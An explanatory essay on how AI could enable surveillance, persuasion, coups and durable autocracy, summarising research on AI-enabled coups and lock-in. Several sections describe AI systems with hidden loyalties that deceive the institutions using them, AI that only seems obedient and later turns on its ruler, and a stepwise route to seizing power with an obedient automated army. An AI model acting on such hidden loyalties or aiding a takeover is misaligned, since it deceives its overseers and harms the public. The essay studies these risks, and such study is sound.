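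| Live facial recognition vans | UK: police search for suspects in public places | Officers have wide discretion, and procedures vary |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands: Amsterdam screened welfare applications for fraud | It wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
| Lavender | Israel: the army selects targets in Gaza | Analysts barely checked its recommendations |
| IJOP | China: police monitor Uyghurs in Xinjiang | Some of its cameras use software designed to detect Uyghurs |
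| Sfera | Russia: Moscow metro passengers pay by face | The law exempts security agencies and police from limits on biometric data |

Six features recurred across the systems:

- excessive reliance on automated decisions
- large, centralised collections of linked data
- police or military use of systems built for other purposes
- gaps in regulation and oversight
- users who ignored the rules
- harm to protected groups, such as ethnic minorities

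None of these requires advanced AI. The researchers had expected clear differences between democracies and autocracies, but did not find them. They also found that scattered systems can be as hard to control as centralised ones. Flock's cameras belong to many businesses, neighbourhoods and police forces, so it is often unclear who is responsible for misuse.

The comparison shows that these features can appear in a democracy, but it can't show that the type of regime makes little difference. The researchers studied only six cases and looked for features that enable repression, leaving those that restrain it for later work. The outcomes also differed. Amsterdam abandoned SlimmeCheck after tests revealed bias, while IJOP and Sfera are still expanding. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, notes that information control and action against people who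 had not yet protested appeared mainly in the Chinese and Russian systems. The American and Israeli systems more often had formal safeguards that did little. Flock's cameras and the British vans are also still spreading, so legal limits on surveillance matter in democracies too.

Feldstein and Joshi find that digital repression is growing across regimes. The average country's score on their measure rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, with increases in the United States, Argentina and Italy as well as China and Russia. They consider AI a major cause. But the measure also covers internet shutdowns and disinformation, neither of which requires AI, so the scores alone don't isolate AI's contribution.

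### Persuading people

AI can produce propaganda without employees who might object. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen* quotes Margarita Simonyan, head of the Russian state broadcaster RT, saying that some of its presenters don't exist, so they need no salary and can't be arrested. AI presenters also can't interrupt the news with an anti-war sign, as the Russian television employee Marina Ovsyannikova did in 2022.

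General AI systems can also argue with people individually. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. Some talked to an AI and others to a human, including champion debaters who had researched the topics and could earn bonuses for persuading them. The debaters changed opinions by 8.3 points more than a conversation about something unrelated to politics did, and the AI changed them by a further 4.6 points. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, whereas debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received coaching.

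A propagandist may not need the most advanced model. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people. Extra training in persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Both made more difference than using a larger model or tailoring messages to each person, but they also made the models' claims less accurate.

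AI can influence views of politicians as well as policies. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,000 Americans talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. About six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). Similar experiments in Canada and Poland changed ratings of candidates by about ten points (Smithsonian Magazine, *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*).

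About a third of the initial change remained weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. The effects on votes were smaller, and Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote. A commentary on the research, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, estimates that political advertising changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. That figure is not directly comparable with a change in ratings, because people can rate a candidate more highly and still vote for someone else.

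Conversations with AI can also lead people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used chatbots to encourage British adults to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, a conversation increased the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Most of the effect on signing came from people who already supported the cause, so AI may be better at mobilising a government's supporters than at winning over its opponents.

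It is uncertain how much of this would help someone rule a country. Participants in the petition experiments were paid to talk to the chatbot, and *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) notes that most persuasion studies force people to see the message. Outside an experiment, most people can ignore a political chatbot, which PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy* identifies as a major limit on its influence. An autocrat could partly overcome this by blocking foreign chatbots and putting an approved one into schools, phones and public services, which would also give opponents less chance to reply.

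But signing a petition requires little sacrifice, and none of these experiments tested whether AI could persuade people to accept hunger, conscription or a relative's arrest. They also did not test a chatbot that users knew belonged to a government they feared. Carrozza and colleagues argue that visible surveillance and censorship can reduce trust in the institutions responsible, which could make official chatbots less convincing.

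### State media in language models

A government can influence what AI tells people without building its own chatbot. Companies train language models on huge collections of web pages, and state media are usually free to read. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces this influence in six studies, most of them about China.

The researchers first searched a public collection of Chinese-language training data for wording from articles that the Chinese state had scripted or promoted. They found close matches in 3.1 million documents, 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned some political leaders and institutions, the share reached almost 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a company that excluded those sites would miss most of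 the material.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers further trained Llama 2, an open model, on state-scripted articles. After only 6,400 examples, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. They also asked GPT-3.5, a commercial model, the same questions about Chinese politics in Chinese and English. Human judges read both answers in the same language, without being told which was which, and found the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to the government in 75% of cases.

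A comparison of 37 countries also found that where the media were less free, models tended to give more favourable answers about the government in the country's own language than in English. This is a correlation, and each study alone has other possible explanations, but together the studies make a strong case that state media influence commercial models. Waight and colleagues have since repeated some of the tests on newer models, with similar results.

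Some languages are especially exposed to state media in AI training data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that state media, a category that includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur web pages in a large training collection, compared with 0.19% of the English pages. More than half of the Uyghur state media pages came from government-controlled outlets. In English, the government-controlled share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The recent part of this increase came mainly from independent outlets blocking the software that collects web pages. The 2025 figure also counts broadcasters funded by the US government, such as Voice of America, as controlled, while an older classification puts that year's share at 82%.

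State media also influence models that search for information before answering. When Li and colleagues gave models articles from one country's state media and asked about territorial disputes, the answers moved towards that country's claims. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) examined which of a country's news outlets AI systems cited. State-controlled outlets received 16.7% of the citations when the question was in the country's language and 6.0% when it was in English.

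Someone in an autocracy who asks an American chatbot for an outside view may therefore get an answer shaped partly by their own government. These studies did not measure whether the answers changed anyone's mind. Governments have more direct control over models built at home. China requires companies to restrict politically sensitive content, as *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains. Bernard notes that the Chinese model DeepSeek follows the official line on Taiwan and the 1989 events at Tiananmen Square.

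### How opponents can use AI

Activists can use many of the same tools. A small group could use a language model to answer thousands of potential supporters, and the petition experiments suggest this could turn sympathy into action. It could also help them raise money, since in one of the 2026 persuasion experiments AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children. But both results come from Britain, where it is safe to sign a petition or support a charity. In an autocracy, the government might block the model or read the conversations.

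There is less evidence from real opposition movements. Feldstein and Joshi say that exposing corruption and communicating outside state-controlled media helped Hungary's opposition defeat Orbán, and that young protesters in Nepal and Bangladesh used smartphones and social media to force out their leaders. These cases show the value of digital technology in general but little about AI. In Truex's *Will AI create permanent dictatorships*, the political scientist Molly Roberts expects AI to resemble social media, which helped either protesters or governments, depending on who used it better.

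Opponents can also exploit AI's limits. People in China already wear masks, use coded language and move discussions to private chats. During the protests against zero-covid, demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper, which left censors with no forbidden words to detect. Anastasopoulos argues in the University of Georgia's *The "Calibration Dilemma"* that surveillance gets much of its power from the belief that it sees everything, so people may fear it less once they learn how often it fails. But someone who underestimates the system could be arrested.

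## How a democracy could be taken over from within

Surveillance and propaganda mostly help people who already control a state. Someone who wants to take over a democracy must first deal with generals, judges, officials and ordinary soldiers, who can all refuse to cooperate. AI might let a plotter replace some of these people and outmanoeuvre the rest.

### Coups and aggrandizement without AI

Many coups involve little or no fighting. To explain why, the political scientist Naunihal Singh drew on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants in *Seizing Power*. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect everyone else to do. Officers want to avoid a civil war, and those who pick the losing side may go to prison or die, so most back the side they expect to win. Officers in Ghana told Singh that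 their political views had little to do with their choice, according to Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017).

Suppose an officer loses 100 points if he ends up on the losing side and gains 10 for acting on his convictions. An officer who opposes the coup should resist it if he thinks its chance of success is below 55%. One who favours it should join if he thinks the chance is above 45%. Their opposite convictions make little difference to these thresholds, so a rumour that raises everyone's estimate from 40% to 60% would lead both officers to switch from resisting the coup to joining it.

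This is why plotters hurry to seize a radio station and announce that they have already won. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the researcher describes another tactic from Singh's book. The plotters call a meeting of the top commanders, declare that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait. If nobody objects, each commander takes the others' silence for support. Bluffing can also defeat a coup. In 1991 the Soviet plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, but his side spread the story that the plotters' troops were deserting, and the plotters called off their attack on the parliament.

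Orbach argues that convictions matter more than Singh allows. When young Japanese officers seized central Tokyo in 1936, some generals were ready to support them until the emperor, whom soldiers regarded as divine, ordered the army to put down the revolt. Broadcasts may also matter less than they used to. Turkish plotters took over a television station in 2016, but Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's iPhone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Australian Outlook adds that Singh's theory works only if both sides care more about avoiding bloodshed within the army than about getting their way.

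In a mature democracy, most soldiers believe in the constitution and expect their colleagues to defend it. This belief and this expectation reinforce each other, so a plotter's claim to have the army's support would not be credible.

Executive aggrandizement requires less of people at any one moment, but it requires their help for years. Legislators must pass the laws, judges must accept them and officials must apply them. The leader also has to keep giving supporters a justification they find acceptable. Venezuela was a healthy democracy for decades before it declined, and by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian.

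Rulers still need cooperation after they take power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular throughout society that it gave way to a more democratic one.

### What AI could change

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The paper examines what would happen if AI surpassed the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, hacking and persuading people, and could also control robots that fully replaced soldiers. No current system can do all of this.

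The potential AI workforce is very large. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2030 the biggest AI company will have enough chips for about 10²³ calculations per second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI became as efficient as a brain, the company could run 1 million to 10 billion copies. Each could work all 8,760 hours of the year, compared with about 1,800 for an average American, so together they could do the work of roughly 5 million to 50 billion people. Even the low end of that range is more than three times Amazon's workforce.

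Three developments could turn this capacity into a means of seizing power.

One way a leader could take over a democracy from within is with an AI workforce that puts the leader's orders above everything else. Human officials sometimes refuse orders. In October 1973, Richard Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal, and the attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than obey. A third official carried out the order, but the outcry was so great that Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor. If such AI had done all three jobs, there might have been no resignations and no outcry.

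A leader could obtain such a workforce without asking for AI that breaks the law. Davidson and colleagues imagine an army that buys robots during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. Even people with good intentions would find this hard to decide, because the authorities may disagree about what the law requires in a constitutional crisis, and a robot may have too little information about the situation to judge.

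AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. Such a system would appear to serve the ministry or army that used it while working for someone else, most likely an executive at the company that built it. Because companies use AI to build more AI, a hidden loyalty might pass from one generation to the next and eventually reach the armed forces without any soldier or official having agreed to it. In 2025, researchers could make AI deceive its users only in crude ways that were easy to discover. Nobody knows whether hidden loyalties will become easier or harder to detect as AI improves. Auditors would be at a disadvantage if their AI was much weaker than the company's, or if the company gave them too little access.

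Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful AI. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and that delay would matter much more if progress accelerated. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research, better software alone would bring as much progress as the previous three years. A company four months ahead of its rivals might then have an overwhelming advantage. Within that company, executives who no longer needed human researchers could keep the best models to themselves.

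Some trends run in the other direction. Davidson and colleagues point out that only four groups trained the most expensive kinds of model between 2000 and 2020, but more than twenty have since. The cost of matching a given level of ability also falls quickly, which helps competitors catch up.

### Routes to power

These developments could support several kinds of takeover.

| Route | Who might attempt it | What they would need | Whose cooperation they could do without |
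|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering the army's robots to seize power | A head of state or senior officer | Robots that put the leader's orders above the law | Soldiers |
| Taking control of the army's robots from outside the chain of command | An AI company executive or a senior official | A hidden loyalty, or far better hacking ability than anyone else | Commanders and soldiers |
| Building a private force | An AI company executive or a head of state | A large lead in AI, and automated factories | Engineers, factory workers and soldiers |
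| Staging a conventional coup with AI's help | A group of officers | Control of the AI that other officers rely on for advice | Commanders who would have organised resistance |
| Dismantling checks from within | An elected leader | AI that does officials' work or gives the leader much better political advice than opponents have | Officials, lawyers and party staff |

Private armies are hard to build in secret because they need many people and take a long time. Davidson and colleagues imagine a company that has automated its own factories and, when the government tries to break it up, uses them to make thousands of small drones. Davidson acknowledged on the AXRP podcast that the scenario of secretly building a force this way relies on the more science-fiction-like claims about what AI could do.

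A conventional coup could use AI without any robots. In one scenario, most of the armed forces rely on the same AI adviser, and a few officers hack it to send everyone the message that the coup already has broad support. This would work much like seizing the radio station, except that each officer would get the news privately from a source they trusted. But as in Turkey, the coup might fail if officers could still call one another.

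An elected leader could also use AI to enforce existing laws more fully. Governments usually lack the staff to make full use of many of their powers. With enough AI lawyers and investigators, a president could pursue every minor offence by opponents and overlook those of allies, while each case remained legal.

### One route, step by step

AXRP's interview includes an account of how an American president might use an automated army. Davidson's version can be broken into five steps.

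1. Tension with China grows, and the armed forces rush to buy autonomous weapons. Congress can refuse to pay for them, and officers can insist on more testing.

2. The president demands that the weapons obey the commander-in-chief, as military drones always have. Officers, lawyers and engineers warn that this would make a coup possible, but the president has already punished other critics and gets his way. Davidson thinks such an army would clearly violate the intention of the US Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text forbids it.

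3. The president begins to ignore laws and court rulings. In the past, officials could have stopped this by refusing to carry out illegal orders. Now AI does much of their work, and the president dismisses those who still refuse.

4. Large crowds protest. A president today would need soldiers or police to clear the streets, and Donald Trump has already clashed with the military over using it against protesters. The robots have no such objections. They probably send people home without shooting, because the president still wants to look legitimate.

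5. Workers go on strike. This could once have made the country ungovernable, but it fails if AI can keep enough of the economy running.

Nobody ever has to announce a coup. The best time to prevent it is during the first two steps, while people still control the budget and decide whose orders the weapons follow. But at that stage they also have the least evidence that the president would abuse this power, so opponents can easily dismiss their warnings as speculation.

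Military robots could also make coups harder. Human soldiers may give in because they think everyone else has. Robots that reliably refused unlawful orders would do so no matter who was winning, so a false broadcast claiming that the coup had succeeded would not change what they did. Whether an automated army protects or threatens a democracy therefore depends heavily on the rules people set before deploying it.

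### Losing control while elections continue

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* and wrote the 80,000 Hours profile on extreme power concentration, thinks a few people could gain control without a coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she describes a future United States that still holds elections. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates, but they increasingly leave this work to big technology companies' AI, and the AI favours candidates who support those companies. Almost nobody has a job, so candidates compete by promising larger government payments. Voters are content because they are getting richer, but a few oligarchs decide the country's foreign policy and investments and influence what people believe.

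Courts could also work normally and still not prevent a takeover. Davidson and colleagues mention that a company could grow faster than the rest of the economy until it controls most of the country's resources, possibly without breaking any law. A court can strike down a decree that cancels an election, but it may have no legal grounds to stop a company that becomes dominant by making better products. American law permits monopolies that do not behave anti-competitively, and antitrust cases often take years.

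Wealth already buys influence, but Hadshar expects it to buy much more with AI. A billionaire who wants a large project done today has to find willing people with the right skills, and organisations become less efficient beyond a certain size. With AI, they could instead pay for more chips and run more copies of the AI system. Hadshar also worries that people would no longer understand what was happening, either because events moved too fast or because powerful people deliberately confused them. Citizens who would have united against an obvious takeover might then never realise that one was happening.

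This overlaps with the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but here a small group of people would still be in charge. Hadshar and Davidson take both this and violent takeovers seriously. Hadshar gives more weight than Davidson does to wealth and control of information, and is most worried about several of these forces acting together.

Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, objected that Americans would be outraged if anyone tried to take away voting rights that earlier generations fought for. Hadshar agreed that the United States probably would not abolish the vote, and she expects governments to share some of the wealth from AI. But later leaders may see less reason to care about people who can no longer strike. Norway's success with oil does not fully reassure her, because by her estimates oil supplies about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue, compared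 with about 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. AI might eventually supply nearly all of a government's revenue.

This case is weakest in explaining why voters could not elect someone who would tax the companies or break them up. Hungary's opposition won despite Orbán's hold on the media, and in experiments so far, most of the effect of AI persuasion on opinions of candidates has faded within weeks. The companies would need much more control over nominations and information than any group has had in an established democracy. Hadshar herself says she would expect only moderate concentration of power if AI stopped improving. Her scenario is more worrying as a slow process, in which each election changes a little less than the one before and no single event alerts the public.

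### Objections and replies

Davidson and colleagues say their argument does not require one AI project to be far ahead of the others, although they think that would make a coup much more likely. This claim is more convincing for a president, who could command the army's robots through political authority without a technical lead. A company that wanted to hide an AI's loyalty from every auditor, hack an army or build its own army would probably need a large lead. With three companies now at the frontier, the president's route looks more plausible than the company's. That could change if one company's AI began to improve itself much faster, or if the government merged the companies into a single national project.

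If several groups have powerful AI, they might use it to stop a plotter. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, raised this point with Davidson, who replied that the other groups might have worse AI or lack the authority to use it. An opposition party could have an excellent AI system and still be unable to install it in the army's robots. Its AI could advise a ministry to reject an illegal order, but only the ministry's own system could reject it.

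Buying military AI from several suppliers would protect better against a coup by a company than against one by a president. Davidson told AXRP that he knew of no case of a weapons manufacturer using its products to stage a coup. He suggested this was because manufacturers need soldiers to operate the weapons and would have to conspire with their competitors. An automated army might remove the need for soldiers, but if there were several suppliers, a company would still have to conspire with the others. For example, one company's AI could control a robot while another's could shut it down. But a president could require every supplier to build AI that obeys the president.

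Davidson suggests that a coup could succeed if 10% of an army's robots were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing whenever the legal situation was unclear. A cautious rule telling robots to stay out of political disputes could therefore help the plotter.

Armed forces also adopt new technology slowly, so human soldiers could remain in charge for many years. Hadshar accepts this in her interview with 80,000 Hours, but notes that the Manhattan Project took only four or five years because the United States feared that Germany would build the bomb first. She cares more about how carefully armed forces adopt AI than how quickly. She would be more comfortable with a steady pace than with a long delay followed by a rush, because armed forces that had bought little AI would have little practice in checking it. If one supplier's AI were far better than everyone else's, the army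 might have no independent way to test it, however much time it took.

A plotter might not have to wait for full automation. Davidson and colleagues note that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and that only ten soldiers carried out Ghana's 1981 coup. Capozza's theoretical model in *When Coups Win* similarly attributes success to weapons, command and closeness to the centre of power, and implies that adding more people contributes nothing in itself. But neither Dahomey nor Ghana was an established democracy, and small forces succeed only if larger ones stand aside. If most American soldiers were still human, loyal to the Constitution and able to talk to one another, a small force of robots could capture the White House and still fail to gain control of the country.

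The armed forces' complexity is another obstacle. A future army would probably have hundreds of different AI systems controlling hundreds of kinds of equipment, rather than millions of identical robots. Davidson thinks a company might find it impossible to keep secret control of all these systems, especially because the armed forces already look for foreign spies and sabotage. He sees this as a reason to hope that a company takeover could be prevented. Complexity offers less protection against a president, who can demand obedience openly.

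AI used in a coup might also pursue goals of its own. Researchers call an AI system aligned if it does what its developers intend. Progress on alignment would make AI less likely to seize power for itself, but the developers might intend it to obey one person, who could use it for a coup. A plotter could also attempt a coup with AI that only seemed obedient. Davidson and colleagues think this might succeed at first, until the AI turned on the new ruler. By then, the coup would have removed many of the people who could have stopped the AI.

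An obviously disobedient system would deter a plotter, and Filan suggested that fear of hidden disobedience might too. A company that had given its AI a hidden loyalty would know that AI could conceal its aims, and might wonder whether the AI was deceiving the company as well. Even a one in twenty chance of this might put off executives who already have comfortable lives. Davidson replied that a company could have good evidence that its AI was obedient, and that many companies may release AI widely despite some risk. He conceded that a plotter would want to put AI into the armed forces faster than a cautious company would, so an executive who took the danger seriously would have another reason not to attempt a takeover.

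In an AXRP interview, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a number he called very made up. He thought it likely that a few companies would control the most powerful AI and that their leaders would want more influence. He was less sure that anyone would take an extreme step, such as building a hidden loyalty into an AI, or that it would work. If the attempt and its success each have a 40% chance, the chance of both is 16%. But the two chances are linked, because a leader who sees no realistic way to seize power is less likely to try. Including the possibility of a presidential takeover would raise the total.

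## Whether an AI-supported autocracy would last

The harm from a successful takeover would depend largely on how long the new regime survived, and a regime can outlast its ruler. Gamal Abdel Nasser and his fellow officers seized power in Egypt in 1952. Islamic extremists assassinated a later president, Anwar Sadat, hoping to end the regime, but another officer, Hosni Mubarak, quickly replaced him and the regime continued for three more decades. Mass protests forced Mubarak out in 2011, and the regime ended a year later when the officers' candidate lost an election. Another coup removed the elected government in 2013.

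### How autocracies have ended

The political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz recorded how autocratic regimes fell between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They treat a regime as over when the basic rules about who can lead the country change. By this definition, Iran has had two regimes in a row, the shah's and the clerics', with no democracy in between. The shares below come from their book *How Dictatorships Work* (2018).

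| How the regime ended | Share | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|
| Coup | 35% | A few officers, usually for a day or two |
| Election won by someone outside the regime | 26% | Around half of all adults, at little risk |
| Popular uprising | 17% | Large crowds, for days or months |
| Insurgency | 8% | An armed force, sometimes for years |
| Change of rules by insiders | 8% | Members of the ruling group |
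| Foreign intervention | 4% | Another country |
| Break-up, absorption or collapse of the state | 2% | Varies |

Coups have since become a much less common way for autocracies to end. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, extended the data to 2017 and found that coups brought down only 9% of the regimes that fell after 2000. Protests brought down 23%, and elections about as many.

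The table has no row for succession because a dispute over who should rule next ends a regime only through another event, such as a coup. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) found that only about 45% of leadership changes ended the regime. Personalist regimes, in which one person controls policy and appointments, were much more likely to fall with their leader.

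### How AI could close the exits

A ruler could make coups harder by guarding the palace with robots and using AI to monitor officers. Many dictators already create security forces loyal to them personally. Dictators with such a force began to interfere with army promotions in almost 10% of the years studied, compared with about 5% for those without one. Party militias and forces raised to fight rebels had no clear effect. Geddes and colleagues infer that officers are less likely to resist when they expect the ruler's guards to fight to the end. Reliably obedient robots might deter officers even more. But officers have sometimes staged coups partly because they resented such guards and their better weapons, so a ruler would be in danger while the robots were still arriving.

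AI would also change the choices of civilian insiders. Geddes and colleagues model an insider who compares the rewards of loyalty with those of joining the opposition, given the regime's chance of survival. In a simplified version, suppose an official's job is worth 10 points, a job under the next regime would be worth the same, and the penalty for opposing a regime that survives is 20 points. The official should defect only if the regime's chance of survival is below 25%. If AI surveillance doubles the penalty, the threshold falls to 17%, which makes defection less likely. But if AI then takes the official's job, the official has less to lose and the threshold rises to 20%, so replacing insiders undoes some of the protection the regime gains by watching them.

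Ruling parties expected to win some of the elections that ended their regimes. AI could make this mistake rarer by predicting the result, or it could help the ruler rig the vote. A ruler could also stop holding competitive elections, but this might encourage opponents to try something more dangerous, such as a coup. Dictatorships without multiparty elections averaged 14 coup attempts per 100 years of rule, compared with fewer than 10 for those with them. The gap narrowed after 1990, and other differences between the two groups may explain part of it.

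A ruler facing an uprising could use AI to identify organisers and robots to clear the streets. However, the evidence that surveillance prevents protest is mixed, and uprisings can grow faster than anyone expects. Most people hide their opposition while a regime looks secure, and each person who speaks out makes it safer for others to do the same. An AI system trained on what people said in quiet times might miss the danger until the crowds were large.

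Drones could make it harder for insurgents to hide, unless a foreign government gave them drones too. A lead in military AI could deter an invasion, but a regime that fell behind its rivals would become easier to defeat. AI might help a government hold a divided country together, though provincial leaders with their own AI could find it easier to break away.

Insiders sometimes end a regime, for example by giving everyone the vote. AI could prevent this if it ran the government according to the founder's instructions and rejected new ones. As long as anyone in the ruling group can change the instructions, insiders could still end the regime.

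Relying on fewer people might also push a regime towards one-person rule, which has usually been short-lived. According to Geddes and colleagues, the median personalist or military regime lasted eight years, compared with 14 for all autocracies. More than two-thirds of personalist leaders faced exile, prison or death after losing power, which gives them a strong reason not to leave peacefully. Democracy followed in nearly three-quarters of cases when a regime ended through an election or a change of rules, but in fewer than one in five when force or mass protest brought it down. If AI prevented peaceful transitions, a regime might still fall, but another autocracy would be more likely to replace it.

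### The arithmetic of durability

Suppose a regime has the same chance h of ending in any given year. Its expected life is 1/h years, and its chance of surviving T years is (1 − h)^T. Between 2001 and 2017, about 3.8% of autocracies collapsed each year, not counting those that foreign armies removed, so 4% is a reasonable starting value for h.

| | h = 4% | h = 1% | h = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected life | 25 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
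| Chance of surviving 50 years | 13% | 61% | 95% |
| Chance of surviving 100 years | 2% | 37% | 90% |
| Chance of surviving 1,000 years | Practically zero | 1 in 23,000 | 37% |

Coups, elections and uprisings together account for slightly more than three-quarters of past regime endings. If AI prevented the kinds of ending that made up three-quarters of the risk, the annual risk of the regime ending, h, would fall from 4% to 1%, and its expected life would quadruple. Many people would then live their whole lives under the regime, but it would still probably end within a century.

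Reducing the yearly risk from 4% to 0.1% would be much harder, because AI would have to remove 97.5% of it. Foreign intervention caused 4% of past endings, so even if AI eliminated every other cause, the yearly risk would still be 0.16% (4% of 4%). To last a thousand years, a regime would therefore have to reduce the threat from other countries as well as from its own people.

The historical shares probably overstate the effect of closing exits, since opponents who can't use one exit may try another. The yearly risk of ending also differs between regimes, from about 2% for monarchies to 13% for military regimes, and it can change over time. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI that can do research to compress a century of technological progress into a decade. If this also brought a century of political shocks, a regime with a normal yearly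 risk of 4% would have a 2% chance of surviving the decade.

Digital tools have not clearly reduced autocracies' risk of collapse so far. Frantz and colleagues measured how much autocracies monitored and censored social media, filtered the internet or shut it down. Regimes that scored one point higher on this scale, slightly more than a typical difference between regimes, had a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower. From a starting risk of 3.7%, a reduction of that size would raise a regime's expected life from 27 to about 42 years. But when a regime increased its digital repression, its risk did not change by a statistically significant amount, so the more repressive regimes may have survived for other reasons. The data include only 41 collapses and end before today's AI systems existed.

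Uncertainty about h, the annual chance that the regime ends, matters most over very long periods. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI leaves h at 1% and a 10% chance that it reduces h to 0.01%. The chance that the regime lasts a thousand years is then about 9%, almost all of it from the case where h is 0.01%. Using the average value of h instead would give about 1 in 8,500. The argument about permanent autocracy is therefore mainly about whether AI could bring h close to zero.

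### The case for lock-in

Lock-in means that a state of affairs, such as a regime, becomes extremely hard to change for a very long time. The economist Bryan Caplan argued early on, in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), that this could happen to totalitarian regimes, which try to control almost every part of people's lives. Such regimes have tended to soften after a change of leader, as the Soviet Union did under Nikita Khrushchev. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Caplan attributes this to news from freer countries, which showed people how differently they could live.

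Caplan described a dilemma for a totalitarian ruler in a post on Econlib (2005). The regime will last only if each new leader remains committed to it. But while freer rivals exist, the regime must either let future leaders learn from the outside world or fall dangerously behind, and what they learn may weaken their commitment.

Caplan's argument for lasting totalitarianism depends on two premises. The first is that technology solves the problem of succession, for instance by greatly extending the ruler's life. The second is that no free countries are left for comparison, either because there is a world government or because every country has become totalitarian. In a later Econlib (2008) post, Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand, but admitted that this involved guesswork.

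AI could solve the problem of succession without keeping the ruler alive. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) examines this possibility, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. A ruler could then record detailed aims in an AI system and store copies in many places. Error-correcting software could preserve those aims almost perfectly for millions of years.

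The systems would also have to keep following those aims as they learned about a changing world. The regime could regularly reset the systems, or restart an untouched copy of the original for each important decision. It could also ask many copies and follow the majority. If each copy judged 10% of cases wrongly and the copies' mistakes were independent, a majority of 11 would be wrong only about once in 3,400 cases. But voting would not correct a mistake that all the copies shared. A very cautious regime could avoid unfamiliar questions by halting philosophical and technological progress, although that might leave it unable to deal with later dangers.

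For an autocracy to last indefinitely in this way, several things would have to be true:

- AI can do all the work that the regime needs to survive.
- Its developers can make it reliably pursue the ruler's aims.
- The regime can detect and correct any later change in those aims.
- No rival has enough economic or military power to challenge it.
- The ruler wants to bind future leaders, and nobody with the power to stop this does so.

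Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about what would be technically possible, and do not claim that it is likely. They accept that almost nobody might want to create a government they could never change. They also think that if developers kept building more AI without managing to make it reliable, AI systems would probably end up in charge, which would be no better for the population.

The assumption that the regime would have no rivals is especially demanding. In the scenario where it could last for millions of years, a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to create the regime and let it defend itself. It would then need only enough surveillance to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a competing power or settling in space beyond its reach. 80,000 Hours notes that no totalitarian state has come close to such dominance. If several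 strong democracies remained, they could offer an alternative and perhaps help bring the regime down.

Even people who take lock-in seriously have doubts about it. The Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"* calls lock-in one of the weakest parts of the blog's argument that AI could make this century the most important in history. The post describes the blog's earlier discussion of lock-in as hand-wavy and based partly on informal notes by Jess Riedel, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*. That work explains in much more detail how lock-in could happen, but nobody can test a prediction about a regime that lasts for millions of years.

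### How AI could weaken a ruler

Automation could leave millions of people without work and with time to protest. Geddes and colleagues note that people who receive a steady income from a regime seldom join a movement against it, and that mass protests are most likely to bring down a ruler when economic trouble interrupts those benefits. A government with enough income from AI could pay people to stay quiet, much as oil states do. The regime would be most at risk after AI had destroyed many jobs but before it brought in enough money to support the people who had lost them. 80,000 Hours suggests that a completely secure ruler might have less reason to censor or torture people.

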